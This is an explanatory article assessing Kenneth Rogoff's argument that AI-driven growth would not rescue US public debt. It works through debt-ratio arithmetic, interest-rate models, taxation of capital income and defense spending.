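# Kenneth Rogoff on whether an AI productivity boom would rescue US public debt

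## Rogoff's claim and the arithmetic of public debt

Kenneth Rogoff is a professor of economics at Harvard University. From 2001 to 2003 he was chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble. With Carmen Reinhart he wrote *This Time Is Different*, a history of eight centuries of financial crises. He writes in *Editorials* that his monthly newspaper column runs in over 50 countries. His standing on public debt comes partly from a dispute about interest rates. In the 2010s some leading economists held that slow growth and very low real interest rates (rates after subtracting expected inflation) would last for decades, a view called secular stagnation. Rogoff thought the low rates were an after-effect of the 2008 financial crisis. Long-term rates have since risen sharply, as he points out in his 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay *America's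 Coming Crash*.

Rogoff accepts that artificial intelligence (AI) may speed up US growth, but he denies that the extra growth alone would make the federal debt sustainable. Debt is sustainable in this sense if it stops rising relative to the economy without default, a burst of inflation or a forced budget correction. He thinks faster growth and heavy AI investment tend to push up interest rates, tax revenue may lag behind output, and spending may rise, notably on defense.

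### Bessent's claim and the size of the debt

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, is the best-known proponent of the opposite view. As the host Rebecca Patterson paraphrased him on the Council on Foreign Relations' podcast *Can AI Help the U.S. ‘Grow’ Its Way Out of Debt?*, Bessent told a Group of 20 meeting in North Carolina in 2026 that the world is awash in debt and that growth is the only way out. Rogoff, who disagrees, writes in *Is the Trump Treasury panicking?* (2026) that Bessent has repeatedly assured markets that the heavy borrowing is temporary, because AI-led growth will bring in so much tax revenue that the deficit soon falls from roughly 6% of gross domestic product (GDP, a year's output) to about 3%. Rogoff's summary doesn't specify when the deficit would reach 3% or what growth rate would get it there.

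Gross federal debt crossed $40 trillion on August 19, 2026, as Aiyar reported in *Govts’ carry trade a rising global risk* (2026). That total includes money the government owes to itself, chiefly through trust funds such as Social Security's. Debt held by the public, which is what the government owes to outside lenders, was about $32 trillion in November 2026, by the figures in Wolfers's *Could the AI Boom Solve America's Debt Problem?* (2026). The arithmetic below uses the smaller figure, and "debt ratio" here means debt held by the public divided by GDP.

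Frankel (2025) reports in *How will unsustainable US debt end?* that this ratio stood at 99% in November 2025 and that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's nonpartisan forecaster, expected it to pass the record from the end of the Second World War. Interest payments have grown along with the debt. In fiscal year 2024 the government spent $880 billion on interest and $850 billion on defense, according to Rogoff's *Foreign Affairs* essay. In late 2026, Wolfers still put spending on interest above spending on defense.

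### How the debt ratio moves

Suppose a government owed an amount B at the end of last year, when GDP was Y. This year the debt grows by interest at the average rate r, and also by the primary deficit, which is spending other than interest minus revenue. GDP grows at the rate g. The new debt is then (1 + r)B plus the primary deficit, and the new GDP is (1 + g)Y. Divide the first by the second, subtract last year's ratio, and what remains is:

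change in debt ratio = primary deficit ratio + ((r − g)/(1 + g)) × last year's debt ratio

The rates r and g must both be nominal or both be real. Their difference, r − g, is the interest-growth gap. When it is negative, existing debt shrinks relative to the economy even without repayment, and the government can run a modest primary deficit every year without raising the debt ratio. Jared Bernstein, who headed President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, used to find this reassuring. He recalls in Krugman's *Jared Bernstein on Debt* (2026) that as long as growth exceeded the interest rate and deficits stayed in a normal range, the country could service its debt "without breaking a sweat". He grew more worried when the two rates moved closer together.

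Suppose the debt ratio is 100%, the primary deficit is 3% of GDP, nominal r is 3.5% and nominal g is 4%. Because r is half a point below g, the second term lowers the ratio by about 0.5 points. The primary deficit adds 3 points, so the ratio rises by about 2.5 points in the year. Interest comes to about 3.4% of GDP, which makes the total deficit 6.4%. These round figures are close to the official ones. CBO, as Rogoff cites it, expected an average interest rate of 3.6% through 2055 and real growth of 1.8% a year over the next decade, which with 2% inflation is a little under 4% nominal.

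In the simplest version of the hoped-for boom, growth rises by one point and nothing else changes. With g at 5%, the second term subtracts 1.4 points instead of 0.5, and the ratio rises by about 1.6 points a year. The Trump administration was counting on roughly the same extra point in 2025, when it projected real growth of 2.8% against CBO's 1.8%. In Rogoff's illustration, an economy doubles in 39 years at 1.8% growth and in 25 years at 2.8%.

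Starting from 100%, the ratio reaches about 125% after ten years in the slower case and about 115% in the faster one. Even in the faster case, it is still rising. With the primary deficit at 3% of GDP and r at 3.5%, nominal growth would have to reach about 6.7% to hold the ratio steady.

This understates Bessent's argument, because he expects growth to shrink the primary deficit too. That happens if revenue keeps pace with the economy and spending grows more slowly. Suppose revenue starts at 17% of GDP and spending other than interest starts at 20%. GDP and revenue then grow at 5% a year, while that spending grows at its pre-boom rate of 4%. After ten years, spending other than interest is about 18.2% of GDP and the primary deficit is 1.2%. The debt ratio peaks near 105% in the eighth year and then slowly falls. An extra point of growth can therefore stabilize the debt ratio, provided that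 Congress spends none of the added revenue for a decade and interest rates don't change. Even then, the total deficit in the tenth year is about 4.7% of GDP, roughly halfway to Bessent's target.

The target is sensible. At 4% nominal growth, a debt ratio of 100% shrinks by about 3.8 points a year before any new borrowing, so a total deficit of 3% of GDP would lower it by about 0.8 points a year. But the target would be hard to reach. Interest alone takes 3.4% of GDP in the example, so the rest of the budget would have to move from a deficit of 3% to a small surplus.

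These calculations hold r fixed. If the average interest rate rose by the same one point as growth, the first-year increase in the ratio would be back at 2.5 points, which is why Rogoff's case depends so heavily on his objection about interest rates. Growth exceeds the average interest rate by only a small margin to begin with. Ma's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh is actually managing U.S. debt costs not inflation* (2026) ran in *Fortune* on November 1 under a headline warning that interest rates could top GDP growth soon. The r in the formula follows market rates with a delay, because it averages over bonds that the Treasury sold years ago at lower rates and replaces only as they come due.

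Rogoff's rule of thumb is that a one-percentage-point rise in the average interest rate on US debt adds $370 billion a year to interest costs. He based this on gross debt of $37 trillion, which somewhat overstates the burden because the government pays part of the interest to its own trust funds. On the $32 trillion held by the public, the same rise would cost $320 billion a year, or about 1% of GDP.

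### The case in *America's Coming Crash*

Rogoff's longest treatment of the question is his 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay, in which he agrees with the optimists more than the title suggests. He writes that AI provides a real basis for the administration's growth projections, and that this basis has little to do with the tax and spending bill of July 2025. He calls the progress of AI research breathtaking. But he expects bottlenecks in the medium term, including energy, data regulation and legal liability, and he thinks layoffs could bring populists to power whose policies slow AI down.

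Rogoff notes that the short pandemic recession and the government's response to it added debt worth about 15% of GDP, and that the global financial crisis added closer to 30%. He thinks it reasonable to assume that another shock approaching this size will come within five to seven years, perhaps a cyberwar, a financial crisis or a pandemic. He suggests reading CBO's modest growth forecast as a kind of average that accounts for both the chance of fantastic AI-driven growth and the chance of a new shock.

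The worked example makes this look like a strong point. Ten years of an extra point of growth, with the primary deficit unchanged, left the debt ratio about 10 points lower than it would otherwise have been. One pandemic-sized shock would more than erase that gain. If Congress also saved the windfall, the gain was about 20 points, enough to absorb a pandemic but not a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis. Rogoff offers no calculation for his guess of five to seven years. Still, whatever the right dates are, a forecast that includes the boom but leaves out every recession is lopsided.

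If growth doesn't solve the debt problem, Rogoff argues, every remedy left to the government hurts someone. It could default outright, as he says it did in 1933 when President Roosevelt cancelled the clause that let bondholders demand gold. It could let inflation reduce the real value of the debt, though this works poorly on short-term debt, which the Treasury soon has to refinance at higher rates. It could practise financial repression, which means steering banks, pension funds and insurers into government bonds so that the state can borrow below the market rate. The US debt ratio fell by more than 40% between 1945 and 1955, and Rogoff credits repression with much of that fall. Finally, the government could choose austerity, by raising taxes or cutting spending. An AI productivity boom is appealing because it seems to make all of these remedies unnecessary.

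### The October 2026 column and the wider record

Rogoff returned to the argument in a column of early October 2026, published in English as *America's looming debt problem* and in the Croatian daily *Poslovni dnevnik* as *Je li dužnička kriza jedini način da Amerika preispita prioritete?* ("Is a debt crisis the only way for America to rethink its priorities?"). He compares US fiscal policy to a train racing along a winding mountain track that nobody will slow down for fear of running late and losing their job. The deficit is about 6% of GDP despite solid growth, which matters for Bessent's claim because deficits ought to shrink in good years.

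The column also describes how debt crises begin. A country has historically high debt, which is manageable while interest rates are low. Then rates rise, perhaps because of global trends, a change of government or fading memories of earlier crises. Rogoff thinks the United States is at about this point. Higher rates would be less of a problem if the government had locked in cheap long-term loans, as most homeowners did. Those homeowners still have low monthly payments, while new mortgages cost more than 7%. In six years, interest has gone from a side issue to the second-largest item in the federal budget, and Rogoff expects it to become the largest soon. The government could respond by raising taxes or cutting spending, but it has mostly borrowed more.

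Rogoff does not predict an immediate debt crisis. With luck, investors will keep assuming that the government will fix its finances in time. At some point it will probably trim the deficit a little to reassure them. That often works, but after many years of small reductions, investors may demand larger ones.

The homeowner comparison also applies to Bessent's debt policy. In the August column, Rogoff objects to the Treasury's plan to buy back long-term bonds and fund itself with short-term debt instead. The plan would save money if rates soon fall, as Bessent expects and Rogoff concedes they might. If they do not, the average rate r will catch up with market rates faster.

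The October column belongs to a series of statements:

- 2024: Rogoff took up the question in a column on economists and scientists.
- June 2025: He gave an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which also took in China's 2010 stimulus and the local government debt that followed.
- September 2025: *Foreign Affairs* published "America's Coming Crash" in its September/October issue.
- October 2025: It would be "reckless", Rogoff (2025) wrote in a Project Syndicate column, to rely on AI for budget problems that politicians cannot resolve.
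- April 2026: AI could help with deficits but is likelier to make them worse first, in the judgment of Rogoff, in *Will AI solve wealthy countries’ debt woes?*
- August 26, 2026: *Business Standard* ran the column on Bessent, which calls painless deficit reduction wishful thinking while allowing that it could happen.
- August 28, 2026: Rogoff gave two interviews at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, during the annual central bankers' conference, one on the need for a shock before Washington acts and one with the economist Steve Davis for the Hoover Institution's *Real Interest Rates And Fiscal Prudence* (2026).
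- About October 1, 2026: Project Syndicate distributed the column with the speeding train.
- October 12, 2026: The Chinese financial portal Eastmoney reported an interview in which Rogoff said that AI would not solve the debt problem.
- November 2026: He spoke on a panel in Seoul.

### From a drag on growth to fear of a crisis

Rogoff's worry about public debt used to be milder. His best-known work on the subject, a paper with Reinhart, found that periods of very high public debt in advanced economies tend to coincide with slower growth. The paper sorted countries by whether their debt was above or below 90% of GDP, and many readers took 90% to be a threshold at which growth collapses. Rogoff (2025) insists in *The Perils of Economic Centrism in a Polarized World* that it was never one. On this view, debt weighs on future prosperity, but a country can carry it for a very long time.

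By the autumn of 2026, Rogoff was telling an interviewer that he had only recently begun to worry about an outright US debt crisis, as quoted in *前IMF首席警告称：美国债务危机靠AI解决不了！* (东方财富网 [Eastmoney], 2026). "Recently" is a little loose, because he had already written in *Foreign Affairs* the year before that such a crisis "no longer seems far-fetched". In that essay, he added the fear of a crisis to his older view that debt is certain to slow growth.

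Rogoff says he shifted his view because interest rates rose and Washington did not respond. He made the point at Jackson Hole, 杨 reported in *哈佛经济学家Rogoff：美国需要一场“危机冲击”才能解决债务问题*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. He says a crisis comes when a shock hits a country with no resilience left, and he considers the recent war with Iran a small shock compared with what the following five years could bring. The possible triggers he lists include cyberwar and disruption from AI itself, so in his view the technology Bessent is counting on could also set off the crisis.

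Rogoff does not say when the crisis would come, and in the October interview he said that perhaps nothing will happen for 15 years. That is a fair admission, but it makes the crisis forecast much harder to test than the claim about growth and the debt ratio, which anyone can check against each year's budget figures.

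## How AI-driven growth could raise interest rates

Interest rates settle where the amount people want to save matches the amount that companies, households and governments want to borrow and invest. Rogoff thinks an AI boom big enough to raise growth would also increase the demand for savings and could shrink the supply. He therefore finds it unrealistic to assume, as the simplest hopeful case does, that growth could rise by a percentage point without changing interest rates.

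### Data centers, automation and saving

Companies have to pay for data centers, chips and power plants before any productivity gain arrives, and they compete with home buyers and the Treasury for the same savings. Rogoff described "a huge thirst for investment funds to finance AI" in a 2026 interview, Harvard Magazine's *‘Don’t Hold Your Breath’ for the Return of Low Interest Rates*. A year earlier, in *China is digging out of a crisis*, he stressed energy and told Patel that "AGI and AI are upward pressures on interest rates". AGI (artificial general intelligence) there meant AI able to do any job that people do purely on computers. Rogoff also said in Seoul that demand for AI infrastructure may push up resource prices and living costs, according to EconoTimes' *Rogoff Warns South Korea’s AI Boom Could Deepen Fiscal Strains* (2026). Higher inflation would raise nominal interest rates because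 lenders want compensation for it, but it would also raise nominal GDP, so the real rate matters more for the debt ratio.

An investment boom ordinarily limits itself, because each additional machine has fewer workers to run it and so adds less to output, and because rising wages reduce profits. AI that does the workers' jobs weakens both limits, so the return on capital stays high and companies keep investing. Rogoff told Patel that economists such as Daron Acemoglu have shown that AI can raise or lower wages. But if AI really substitutes for workers, he said, capital becomes more valuable and "you just invest even more".

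Saving may fall at the same time, since people who expect to be richer have less reason to save now. But other forces raise saving. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI raises the demand for funds, but a rise in life expectancy makes workers save more for retirement and lowers the real interest rate by about 0.2%. The size of this effect depends on the assumed change in life expectancy, but its direction matters more here because Americans will be getting older during any AI boom.

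### The textbook link between growth and interest

Economists usually write the saving channel as a short formula:

r = ρ + θ × g

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the real growth rate of consumption per person. ρ (rho) measures impatience, or how much less people value enjoyment next year than the same enjoyment today. θ (theta) measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people as they get richer.

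The formula comes from a household deciding whether to save one more dollar. It gives up a dollar of spending now and gets 1 + r dollars next year. By then it is richer by g, so each dollar is worth about θ × g less to it, and impatience takes off another ρ. The household stops adjusting its plans when the interest just makes up for both losses. Subtracting g from each side gives the interest-growth gap:

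r − g = ρ + (θ − 1) × g

If θ is below 1, faster growth narrows the gap. At exactly 1 the gap stays the same, and above 1 it widens. With ρ at 1% and growth rising from 2% to 3%, the numbers are:

| θ | Real interest rate | Interest-growth gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | rises from 2% to 2.5% | falls from 0 to −0.5 points |
| 1 | rises from 3% to 4% | stays at 1 point |
| 2 | rises from 5% to 7% | rises from 3 to 4 points |

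If θ is 1, growth and interest rates rise by the same amount, and the debt ratio in the baseline example still climbs by about 2.5 points a year. If θ is 2, an extra point of growth raises interest rates by two points, and the ratio climbs by about 3.5 points a year once the Treasury has refinanced all its debt. The boom would then make the debt problem worse, unless it also shrank the primary deficit.

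A θ of 2 is an ordinary assumption. The economist Gabriel Chodorow-Reich used an equivalent value when he asked how strongly productivity drives the results in Rachel's *What Next for r*?* (2025), a paper on interest rates in advanced economies. But the formula is a poor guide to the level of rates. When θ is at least 1 and growth is positive, it always puts the interest rate above growth, whereas the US government has lately borrowed at an average rate slightly below growth.

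It also assumes households that in effect live forever. As Adrien Auclert pointed out in a comment on Rachel's paper, such households would accumulate unlimited wealth if the interest rate rose above the level in the formula. Neither government debt nor an aging population could therefore move the rate in the long run. Rogoff thinks debt is one of the main things pushing rates up, so his argument needs a richer model.

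### The dispute over secular stagnation

Rogoff expects higher rates with or without AI. He told Patel that "AGI is only a piece of it" and listed rising debt, rearmament, climate change, populism and geopolitical fracturing as other factors. He gave Harvard Magazine much the same list.

Rogoff had already linked AI to interest rates in "Economists vs. Scientists on Long-Term Growth", a column published in Liberia's *The New Dawn*. He wrote it in early 2018, judging by its references to DeepMind's chess program of "last December" and to new US tax cuts. He suggested that economists' pessimism about growth was one reason real interest rates were so low. He thought AI and other technologies would eventually prove that pessimism wrong, and that real rates would probably rise along with growth.

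Rogoff later made a fuller case against secular stagnation in *Debt Supercycle versus Secular Stagnation* (2024). He argued that rates had fallen too abruptly to be explained mainly by aging populations and productivity trends, which change slowly. The yield on ten-year inflation-indexed Treasury bonds dropped by almost 3.5 percentage points between June 2007 and November 2012, and it averaged around zero from 2012 to 2021. Rogoff blames most of the drop on the 2008 financial crisis and its aftermath. He sees that crisis as part of a "debt supercycle", a sequence of debt troubles that spread from the United States to Europe and then to China. On this account, the low rates were bound to end. He said in Marginal Revolution's *My Conversation with the excellent Ken Rogoff* (2025) that very low and negative real rates are "not the norm", and he expected rates to return toward the average.

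In the same paper, Rogoff and the economists Rossi and Schmelzing examined real interest rates in eight countries, using records that go back as far as eight centuries. Rates drifted down by only one or two percentage points a century, which makes the plunge after 2008 look like an aberration. But before the Second World War, faster growth was weakly correlated with slightly lower real rates, the opposite of what his argument about AI would suggest. If slow growth did not cause the low rates of the 2010s, it is less obvious that fast growth would bring high ones. Rogoff acknowledges that the link is weak in very long-run data but notes that almost any model implies a strong one. His claim about AI therefore rests more on theory and the visible demand for investment funds than on his own historical work.

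Rachel's findings partly support both sides. He estimates the natural rate, the safe real interest rate toward which an economy tends once short-term disturbances have passed. In his model, it has fallen by about five percentage points since 1970, largely because growth slowed, retirements lengthened and populations grew more slowly, which is close to the secular stagnation explanation. His central estimate for 2025 is 0.6%, within a range of 0% to 1.2%, and without new forces the rate would drift down a little further. But he also finds that market rates had fallen below the natural rate just before the pandemic, so perhaps half of their later jump was a correction, which fits Rogoff's view.

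Something else must explain the rest, and AI is an imperfect candidate. Marco Del Negro, another commentator on Rachel's paper, estimates that the US natural rate rose by about 1.1 points between 2019 and 2024, with a similar but smaller rise across advanced economies. News of an AI-driven pickup in productivity could have caused the rise, but in Rachel's model AI raises rates gradually, and the actual rise was sudden. Del Negro estimates that a decline in the premium investors pay for safe, easily traded government bonds accounts for a third to a half of the rise, though he cannot measure that share precisely.

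Rates have kept climbing since. In August 2026, 杨 reported, the Treasury was paying its highest rate at a 30-year bond auction since 2001, and Rogoff blamed the long build-up of debt on economists' almost religious belief that rates would fall indefinitely. Speaking at Jackson Hole for the Hoover Institution, he said he had been right about secular stagnation. His forecast of rates was right, but why they rose is still in dispute. If debt and lost confidence caused most of the rise, rates could stay high even if the AI productivity boom never comes.

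AI could also bring low rates back. According to EconoTimes' *Krugman Outlines AI, Inflation and Debt Risks to U.S. Economy* (2026), Krugman warned in October 2026 that a collapse in AI investment might leave the economy in a liquidity trap, in which interest rates are near zero and the central bank cannot revive demand by cutting them. Rogoff told Harvard Magazine that a major recession could bring rates down a lot, though probably not to the level of the 2010s. Cheap borrowing would then be of little help to Bessent, because the growth he is counting on would also be gone.

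### Whether growth would outrun interest

*The Race Between Asset Supply and Asset Demand* (Auclert, Malmberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed reason to think that growth could outweigh any rise in interest rates. It treats the interest rate as the price that balances the wealth people want to hold against the assets available, chiefly company shares, physical capital and government bonds. An aging population wants to hold more wealth, which lowers rates, while more government debt adds to the supply of assets, which raises rates.

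Auclert's comment on Rachel approximates the change in the interest rate as the percentage increase in asset supply minus the percentage increase in asset demand, both at a given interest rate, divided by the combined sensitivity of supply and demand to the rate. He and his co-authors put that sensitivity at 28 for the United States, so supply must outgrow demand by 28% to raise the rate by one percentage point. If total wealth is about six times GDP, that means new assets worth nearly 170% of GDP. Data centers worth 10% of GDP would raise the rate by only about 0.06 percentage points.

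In the long run, then, construction does little to raise interest rates. Most of any increase would have to come from higher company valuations and lower saving. Construction could have a larger effect for a few years, while companies need funds faster than savers can adjust.

The newsletter Silicon Continent applied this framework to AI. The productivity slowdown since the 1950s lowered US interest rates by 1.18 percentage points, so an AI boom that fully reversed it would raise them by as much. Auclert's comment gives a slightly smaller figure, 1.03 points, for 1965 to 2024. US growth would rise by more than interest rates, making the existing debt easier to carry. Europe might fare worse because capital moves across borders, and a European country that adopted AI slowly would pay the higher world interest rate without getting the growth. By the same logic, a boom concentrated in the United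 States should raise US growth by more than it raises the world rate.

In Rachel's AI scenario, by contrast, the natural rate rises over several years to more than a percentage point above where it would otherwise have been. He assumes that AI adds 0.75 points to yearly productivity growth for a decade and 0.25 points after that, that companies' markups over cost rise by 2 points, and that workers' share of income gradually falls by up to 1.1 points. If US GDP growth rises by the same 0.75 points and the average interest rate rises by one point, the debt ratio in the baseline example climbs by about 2.8 points a year instead of 2.5, before counting any extra tax revenue.

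Much of the disagreement is about how growth affects a person's pay over a career. In Rachel's model, faster productivity growth makes everyone's income rise more steeply over time, so workers expect higher pay later and save much less now. In the model by Auclert and his co-authors, each new generation starts work at higher pay, but pay rises no more steeply over a career, so individuals have no new reason to save less. Growth still has a milder effect, because younger, richer generations make up more of the economy and save less than older ones. Slower productivity growth accounts for a 2.15-percentage-point fall in rates in Rachel's model, about twice the 1.03 points in the other.

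Auclert regards this as an open question. AI makes it harder to answer because past growth is not much of a guide to who would gain. Rachel's larger number would be the better guess if AI raised the pay of people already at work, but a poor one if most of the gains went to the owners of capital.

In that case inequality would matter too, and both estimates look incomplete on this point. Rich households save more of their income, so a shift of income toward them tends to lower interest rates. Silicon Continent dismisses this as a second-order effect of AI. Yet in Auclert's own figures, rising inequality lowered US rates by 0.92 percentage points between 1965 and 2024, nearly as much as slower productivity growth did. Rachel leaves inequality out of his model, though he mentions in a footnote that uncertainty about AI could make people save more as a precaution. If AI mainly enriched people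 who already save a great deal, rates might rise noticeably less than either model implies.

None of this makes the debt safe. Auclert and colleagues are far less worried about interest rates than Rogoff is, and find that aging could eventually let US debt reach 250% of GDP without raising them. But they also calculate that stabilizing the debt at any level would take a permanent budget improvement of at least 10% of GDP. In the worked example's most hopeful case, where Congress saves all the extra revenue, ten years of faster growth improve the primary balance by 1.8% of GDP.

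### Extra revenue against extra interest

Rogoff made a stronger claim in an October 2026 interview that 东方财富网 reported in Chinese, saying that interest rates will keep rising if AI investment really floods in. With debt above 100% of GDP, the added interest from each percentage-point increase might equal or exceed any extra revenue the government collects.

The arithmetic supports Rogoff for the first few years. A one-point rise in interest rates eventually costs the government 1% of GDP a year. With revenue at 17% of GDP, an extra point of annual growth brings in only 0.17% of GDP in the first year. But the extra growth accumulates, making the economy about 2% larger than it would have been by the second year and about 3% larger by the third, and revenue grows with it.

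The interest bill also rises gradually, as old bonds come due. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that a fifth of the debt comes due each year. All figures are percentages of GDP.

| Year of the boom | Extra revenue | Extra interest, all debt refinanced at once | Extra interest, a fifth refinanced each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
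| 4 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Revenue catches up with interest in the sixth year in both cases, provided that spending does not respond. If the Treasury had to refinance everything at once, the shortfalls before then would total about 2.5% of a year's GDP, and the government would not recoup them until about the eleventh year. With gradual refinancing, they would total less than 0.5%. The real figures would be somewhat worse, since the debt keeps growing and the government pays the higher rate on new borrowing from the start. Even so, the squeeze Rogoff describes would be temporary, and long-dated debt would keep it mild.

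The remark also leaves out that faster growth lowers the debt ratio by raising GDP. From the first year, this offsets an equal rise in interest rates, so any added revenue is a net gain. If Congress again saves all of that revenue and interest rates don't change, the debt ratio peaks near 105% in the eighth year. If the average rate is a full percentage point higher from the start, the debt still stabilizes, but later and at greater expense, with the ratio peaking between 115% and 116% in the thirteenth year.

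Rogoff's conclusion therefore requires interest rates to rise by more than growth does, or else weak revenue or new spending. If rates rose by two points for each point of growth, the debt ratio would reach about 125% after ten years, the same as without a boom, even if Congress saved every dollar. Rogoff conceded to Patel that a big productivity boost that comes quickly "can solve problems".

Timing could still hurt the Treasury, because interest rates may rise before growth does. Savers respond to the income they expect, and companies borrow to build data centers that will pay off later. If rates rose three years before growth, revenue would not catch up until about the ninth year. The Treasury could protect itself by borrowing long-term before rates rise, and Patel asked Rogoff whether the government should be selling hundred-year bonds. Bessent's shift toward short-term debt does the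 opposite. If half the debt came due each year instead of a fifth, the shortfalls in the table would add up to about 2% of GDP, most of the way to the total if the Treasury refinanced everything at once.

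## Why tax revenue may lag and spending may rise

In his columns of October 2025 and April 2026, Rogoff focuses on the primary deficit and hardly mentions AI's effect on interest rates. In the hopeful version of the worked example, revenue keeps pace with GDP and Congress doesn't spend the extra money, so the primary deficit shrinks every year. Rogoff doubts both assumptions.

### Why profits are harder to tax than wages

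AI seems likely to raise the share of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than workers. Governments usually collect less from a dollar of profit than from a dollar of wages, so Rogoff thinks tax revenue is unlikely to grow as quickly as output. A determined government could tax capital income more heavily, but he thinks this is getting harder as wealth becomes more concentrated, mobile and politically powerful. Rogoff wrote in *Kenneth Rogoff warns that fiddling with bond maturities won't save the US*, a reprint of his August 2026 column on Bessent, that AI profits will probably be "much harder to tax than labor income".

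US tax rules mostly support Rogoff's argument. Employers withhold tax from wages every payday, but shareholders owe no tax on a rise in share prices until they sell, and if they die first, their heirs never pay income tax on that gain. Companies can deduct the full cost of most new equipment in the year they buy it, so a company filling data centers with chips reports less taxable profit during the building boom and more later.

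Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the effective tax rate on labor was 25% or more, against about 10% on equipment and software in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. Those low rates apply to ordinary new investment, where deductions matter most. Exceptionally high profits, which the leading AI companies might earn, bear more of the 21% corporate tax. When a rich American receives those profits as dividends, tax on the dividends brings the total to about 40%. But pension funds, universities and foreign investors own much of the stock market and usually pay far less additional tax.

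Suppose income worth 5% of GDP moves from workers, who pay 25% of it in tax, to owners of capital, who pay 15%. Revenue falls by 0.5% of GDP. In the worked example, an extra percentage point of growth a year would make up the loss in about three years.

A shift of 5% of GDP is large. In Rachel's AI scenario, the workers' share falls by at most 1.1 percentage points, which would reduce tax revenue by only about 0.1% of GDP at these tax rates. More than 15% of GDP would have to move from wages to profits to cancel out the revenue gained from ten years of faster growth. So Rogoff is probably right that revenue would lag behind output, but it would still very likely be higher than without AI.

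The result depends much more on whether the government can tax the profits at all. If companies moved them abroad and paid no US tax, a shift of about 6% of GDP would cancel ten years of extra revenue. Capital mobility is therefore a more serious part of Rogoff's argument than the capital share.

One reply is that governments can change what they tax. If capital income made up 40% of GDP after the shift, raising the tax on all of it from 15% to 16.25% would recover the lost 0.5% of GDP, as long as none of it left the country. Congress could also tax consumption, which is harder to move abroad than profit, and owners of capital would pay when they spent their gains. These changes look small, but a consumption tax would also fall on people who had just lost their jobs, and a capital tax would meet opposition from the people whose political influence Rogoff describes.

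### Drones and the defense budget

Rogoff expects AI to make defense more expensive. He argues in the April column that Iran's use of drones shows how AI could erode the US military advantage and force a sharp increase in spending. Cheap drones let a weaker country threaten ships and bases that cost billions, and the defender often has to shoot them down with far more expensive missiles.

He also fears an arms race. In the Oliver Wyman Forum's interview *Economist Sees Warning Signs Amid The Stock Market Rally* (2025), he said that AI has won at chess with extremely aggressive moves that looked unreasonable to people. If AI generals fought the same way and always beat human ones, every army would need them, and a country could hardly stay out of the race to save money.

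Planned US defense spending is already large. The Trump administration requested $1.5 trillion for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. As of August 2026, Congress had not enacted any of that year's defense funding, according to *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* (Daniels 2026). The main Senate bill provides $1.07 trillion. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, that is the largest annual sum in US history after inflation, but only 3.22% of GDP, well below the Cold War average. The $1.5 trillion request would be about 4.5% of the same GDP figure.

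Congress may approve much less. Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate subcommittee that handles defense spending, expected a final total closer to $1 trillion, Beinart reported in *Coons* (2026) on November 23. The White House was also changing its approach after the midterm elections, according to Aviation Week's *Trump Administration Shifts Defense Budget Tactic Given Midterm Votes*. A trillion dollars is about 3% of GDP, roughly the share spent on defense in fiscal year 2024. Rogoff says a surge in military spending appears inevitable, but on Coons's estimate, spending would barely rise as a share of GDP in 2027.

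Most of the money is not for AI. The Senate bill sets aside $202.9 billion for service members' pay and benefits and $47.2 billion for additional munitions, according to the summary in Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. Of the munitions money, $40.6 billion goes to new multiyear contracts for nine established missile types, including Patriot and Tomahawk. Another $1.9 billion buys newer weapons, including low-cost cruise missiles. Cheap weapons might eventually replace expensive ones and save money, but for now the Pentagon is buying both.

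The committee mentions technological changes in warfare, but it also cites closer ties between US adversaries, low munitions stocks and slow procurement. Those pressures would exist without AI, and so would the cost of an aging population, which makes the debt harder to stabilize. Rogoff tends to list them all together, which is reasonable if the aim is to forecast the deficit. But only the spending that AI causes is relevant to whether an AI boom helps or hurts the budget.

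### Displaced workers and older voters

Supporting office workers who lose their jobs to AI could cost the government more than the lost tax revenue. Suppose AI takes over work that used to pay wages worth 2% of GDP, and profits rise by the same amount. At the tax rates in the example, the government would lose 0.2% of GDP in revenue. If it replaced half of the lost wages, it would spend 1% of GDP, five times as much. Ordinary unemployment benefits in most states run out after about six months, so a lasting program on that scale would need a new law.

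It is uncertain whether so many people would stay out of work. Rogoff grants that many goods and services will need human labor for the foreseeable future, and that people could earn a great deal by doing what AI cannot. He also says white-collar workers may adapt better than factory workers did in recent decades. But he thinks AI may change jobs faster than people can find and learn new ones.

In the August column, Rogoff also expects intense populist pressure for more public spending. He told the Oliver Wyman Forum that AI's short-term effect on the labor force would be bigger than that of globalization, which he blames for the rise of populists around the world. He told Patel that if AGI came fast, it would make today's populism "seem like nothing".

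Rogoff thinks political systems are already biased against the young and will become more so as the median voter ages. Congress might then find it easier to borrow than to fund aid for displaced younger workers by trimming pensions or health care for the old.

### The example with lost revenue and new spending

The worked example can now include the revenue loss of 0.5% of GDP and a rise in defense spending of 1% of GDP. The defense figure is an illustration, smaller than the increase the $1.5 trillion request would bring but much larger than the one Coons expected for 2027. In every row of the table, the average interest rate stays at 3.5% and the primary deficit at its new share of GDP.

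| Case | Primary deficit | Rise in the debt ratio in the first year | Debt ratio after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No boom | 3% | 2.5 points | 125% |
| One extra point of growth | 3% | 1.6 points | 115% |
| Extra growth and lost revenue | 3.5% | 2.1 points | 119% |
| Extra growth and new defense spending | 4% | 2.6 points | 124% |
| Extra growth, lost revenue and new defense spending | 4.5% | 3.1 points | 129% |

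Together, the lost revenue and the defense increase make the debt ratio rise faster than it would have without the boom, even if interest rates don't change. The defense increase alone offsets almost all of the benefit of the extra growth, and the lost revenue alone offsets less than half.

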